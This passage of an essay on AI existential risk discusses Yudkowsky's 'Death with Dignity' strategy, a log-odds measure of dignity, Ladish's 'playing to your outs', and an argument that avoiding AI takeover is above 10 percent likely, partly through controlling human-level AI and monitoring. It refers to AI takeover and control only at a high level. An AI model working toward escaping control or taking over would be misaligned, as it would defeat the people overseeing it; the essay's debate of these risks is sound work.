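Someone who works on superintelligence while believing that nobody should build it could make two mistakes. He might decide that since he has given up on his main duty, he needn't bother to test his models, protect them from thieves or be honest about the risks. Or he might do all of this well and conclude that he is behaving responsibly, when he is only being careful about something he believes he shouldn't be doing at all. The skipper has lesser duties too, and ought to tell the other crews what he knows about the stock before they borrow money for new boats.

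### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a new strategy called "Death with Dignity" for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he had co-founded that by then worked on the dangers of AI. He wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and die, and that people might find it hard to keep working when their best efforts would raise the chance of survival from roughly 0 percent to roughly 0 percent. He therefore suggested they aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

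The announcement appeared on April Fool's Day and ended with a joke about the date. But Ladish says in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he has heard Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days.

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Anyone who doubles the odds earns one unit, or bit, of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50 to 67 percent. Twenty bits would raise a chance of one in a million to slightly better than even, though Yudkowsky warned readers not to get their hopes up.

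The measure may be good for morale, but it would be a poor guide to choosing between projects at different levels of risk. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, while raising it from 50 to 67 percent saves about 1.3 billion. Yudkowsky seems to agree, since he says that effort matters more when the odds are closer to even, and that he worked hardest then. The measure also gives no reason to go on if the situation is completely lost, because efforts that can't change the odds earn no dignity, however heroic they are.

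Yudkowsky starts from much the same belief as the "might as well" argument but draws a very different conclusion. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains his proposal as a way around a weakness in human psychology. People who care about humanity's survival but see no decent chance of achieving it may lie in bed depressed, or spend their big technology salaries on short-term pleasures. Giving them a goal they can reach might keep them working. But Yudkowsky also said that, since he probably couldn't prevent the end of the world, he could try a little less hard and be kinder to himself. This is different from taking a job that adds to the danger, because taking some time off harms nobody.

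Yudkowsky also worried that hopelessness would drive people to drastic acts. Someone with a wild plan may say that everyone will die if it fails, so they might as well assume it will work. Yudkowsky replied that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, it makes sense in only one possible world in a thousand, and in the other 999 it uses up resources and may do damage.

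He gave a similar answer to people who would lie or break other moral rules to save the world. Such acts wouldn't save it, he wrote, and if good people lied, nobody could trust them when a real opportunity to cooperate came along. If you expect to fail anyway, you have even less to gain by giving up your principles, which is the opposite of the usual thought that nothing matters any more. But this argument depends on his judgement that drastic acts don't work. A firm rule against such acts would be safer, because the argument won't restrain someone who is convinced that his own plan is the exception.

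Ladish agrees with Yudkowsky's strategy but finds the name depressing, because "dying with dignity" usually means accepting death. He prefers "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind can't win by limiting his losses, so he works out which cards could still save him and plays as though he might draw one. For AI, this could mean looking for better safety methods or for agreements that would slow the race. Ladish admits that his version could tempt people to fix on a comfortable but unlikely hope, and adds that it gives nobody "license to execute bad plans".

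*Success without dignity* challenges the pessimism itself. It puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent, even if the fields studying such risks hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. AI at roughly human level might be easy to control, and people could then use it to deal with more dangerous systems. The paper also argues that most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" from up close, so a badly managed problem isn't necessarily hopeless.

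Part of this optimism came from the fact that the best models of the time had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning. The author expected that to change for the worse, and it has. But the main argument, which doesn't depend on any one training method, is that the future is too uncertain for anyone to be sure of doom and that many kinds of ordinary work could still help, including security, monitoring and talking to regulators. The author suspects some people prefer to believe only a miracle can save us because that belief excuses them from dealing with politics and public relations.

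How much an effort is worth depends heavily on which estimate of the chance of survival is right. If the chance is one in a million, doubling the odds saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If it is one in ten, doubling the odds raises the chance to about 18 percent and saves roughly 650 million.
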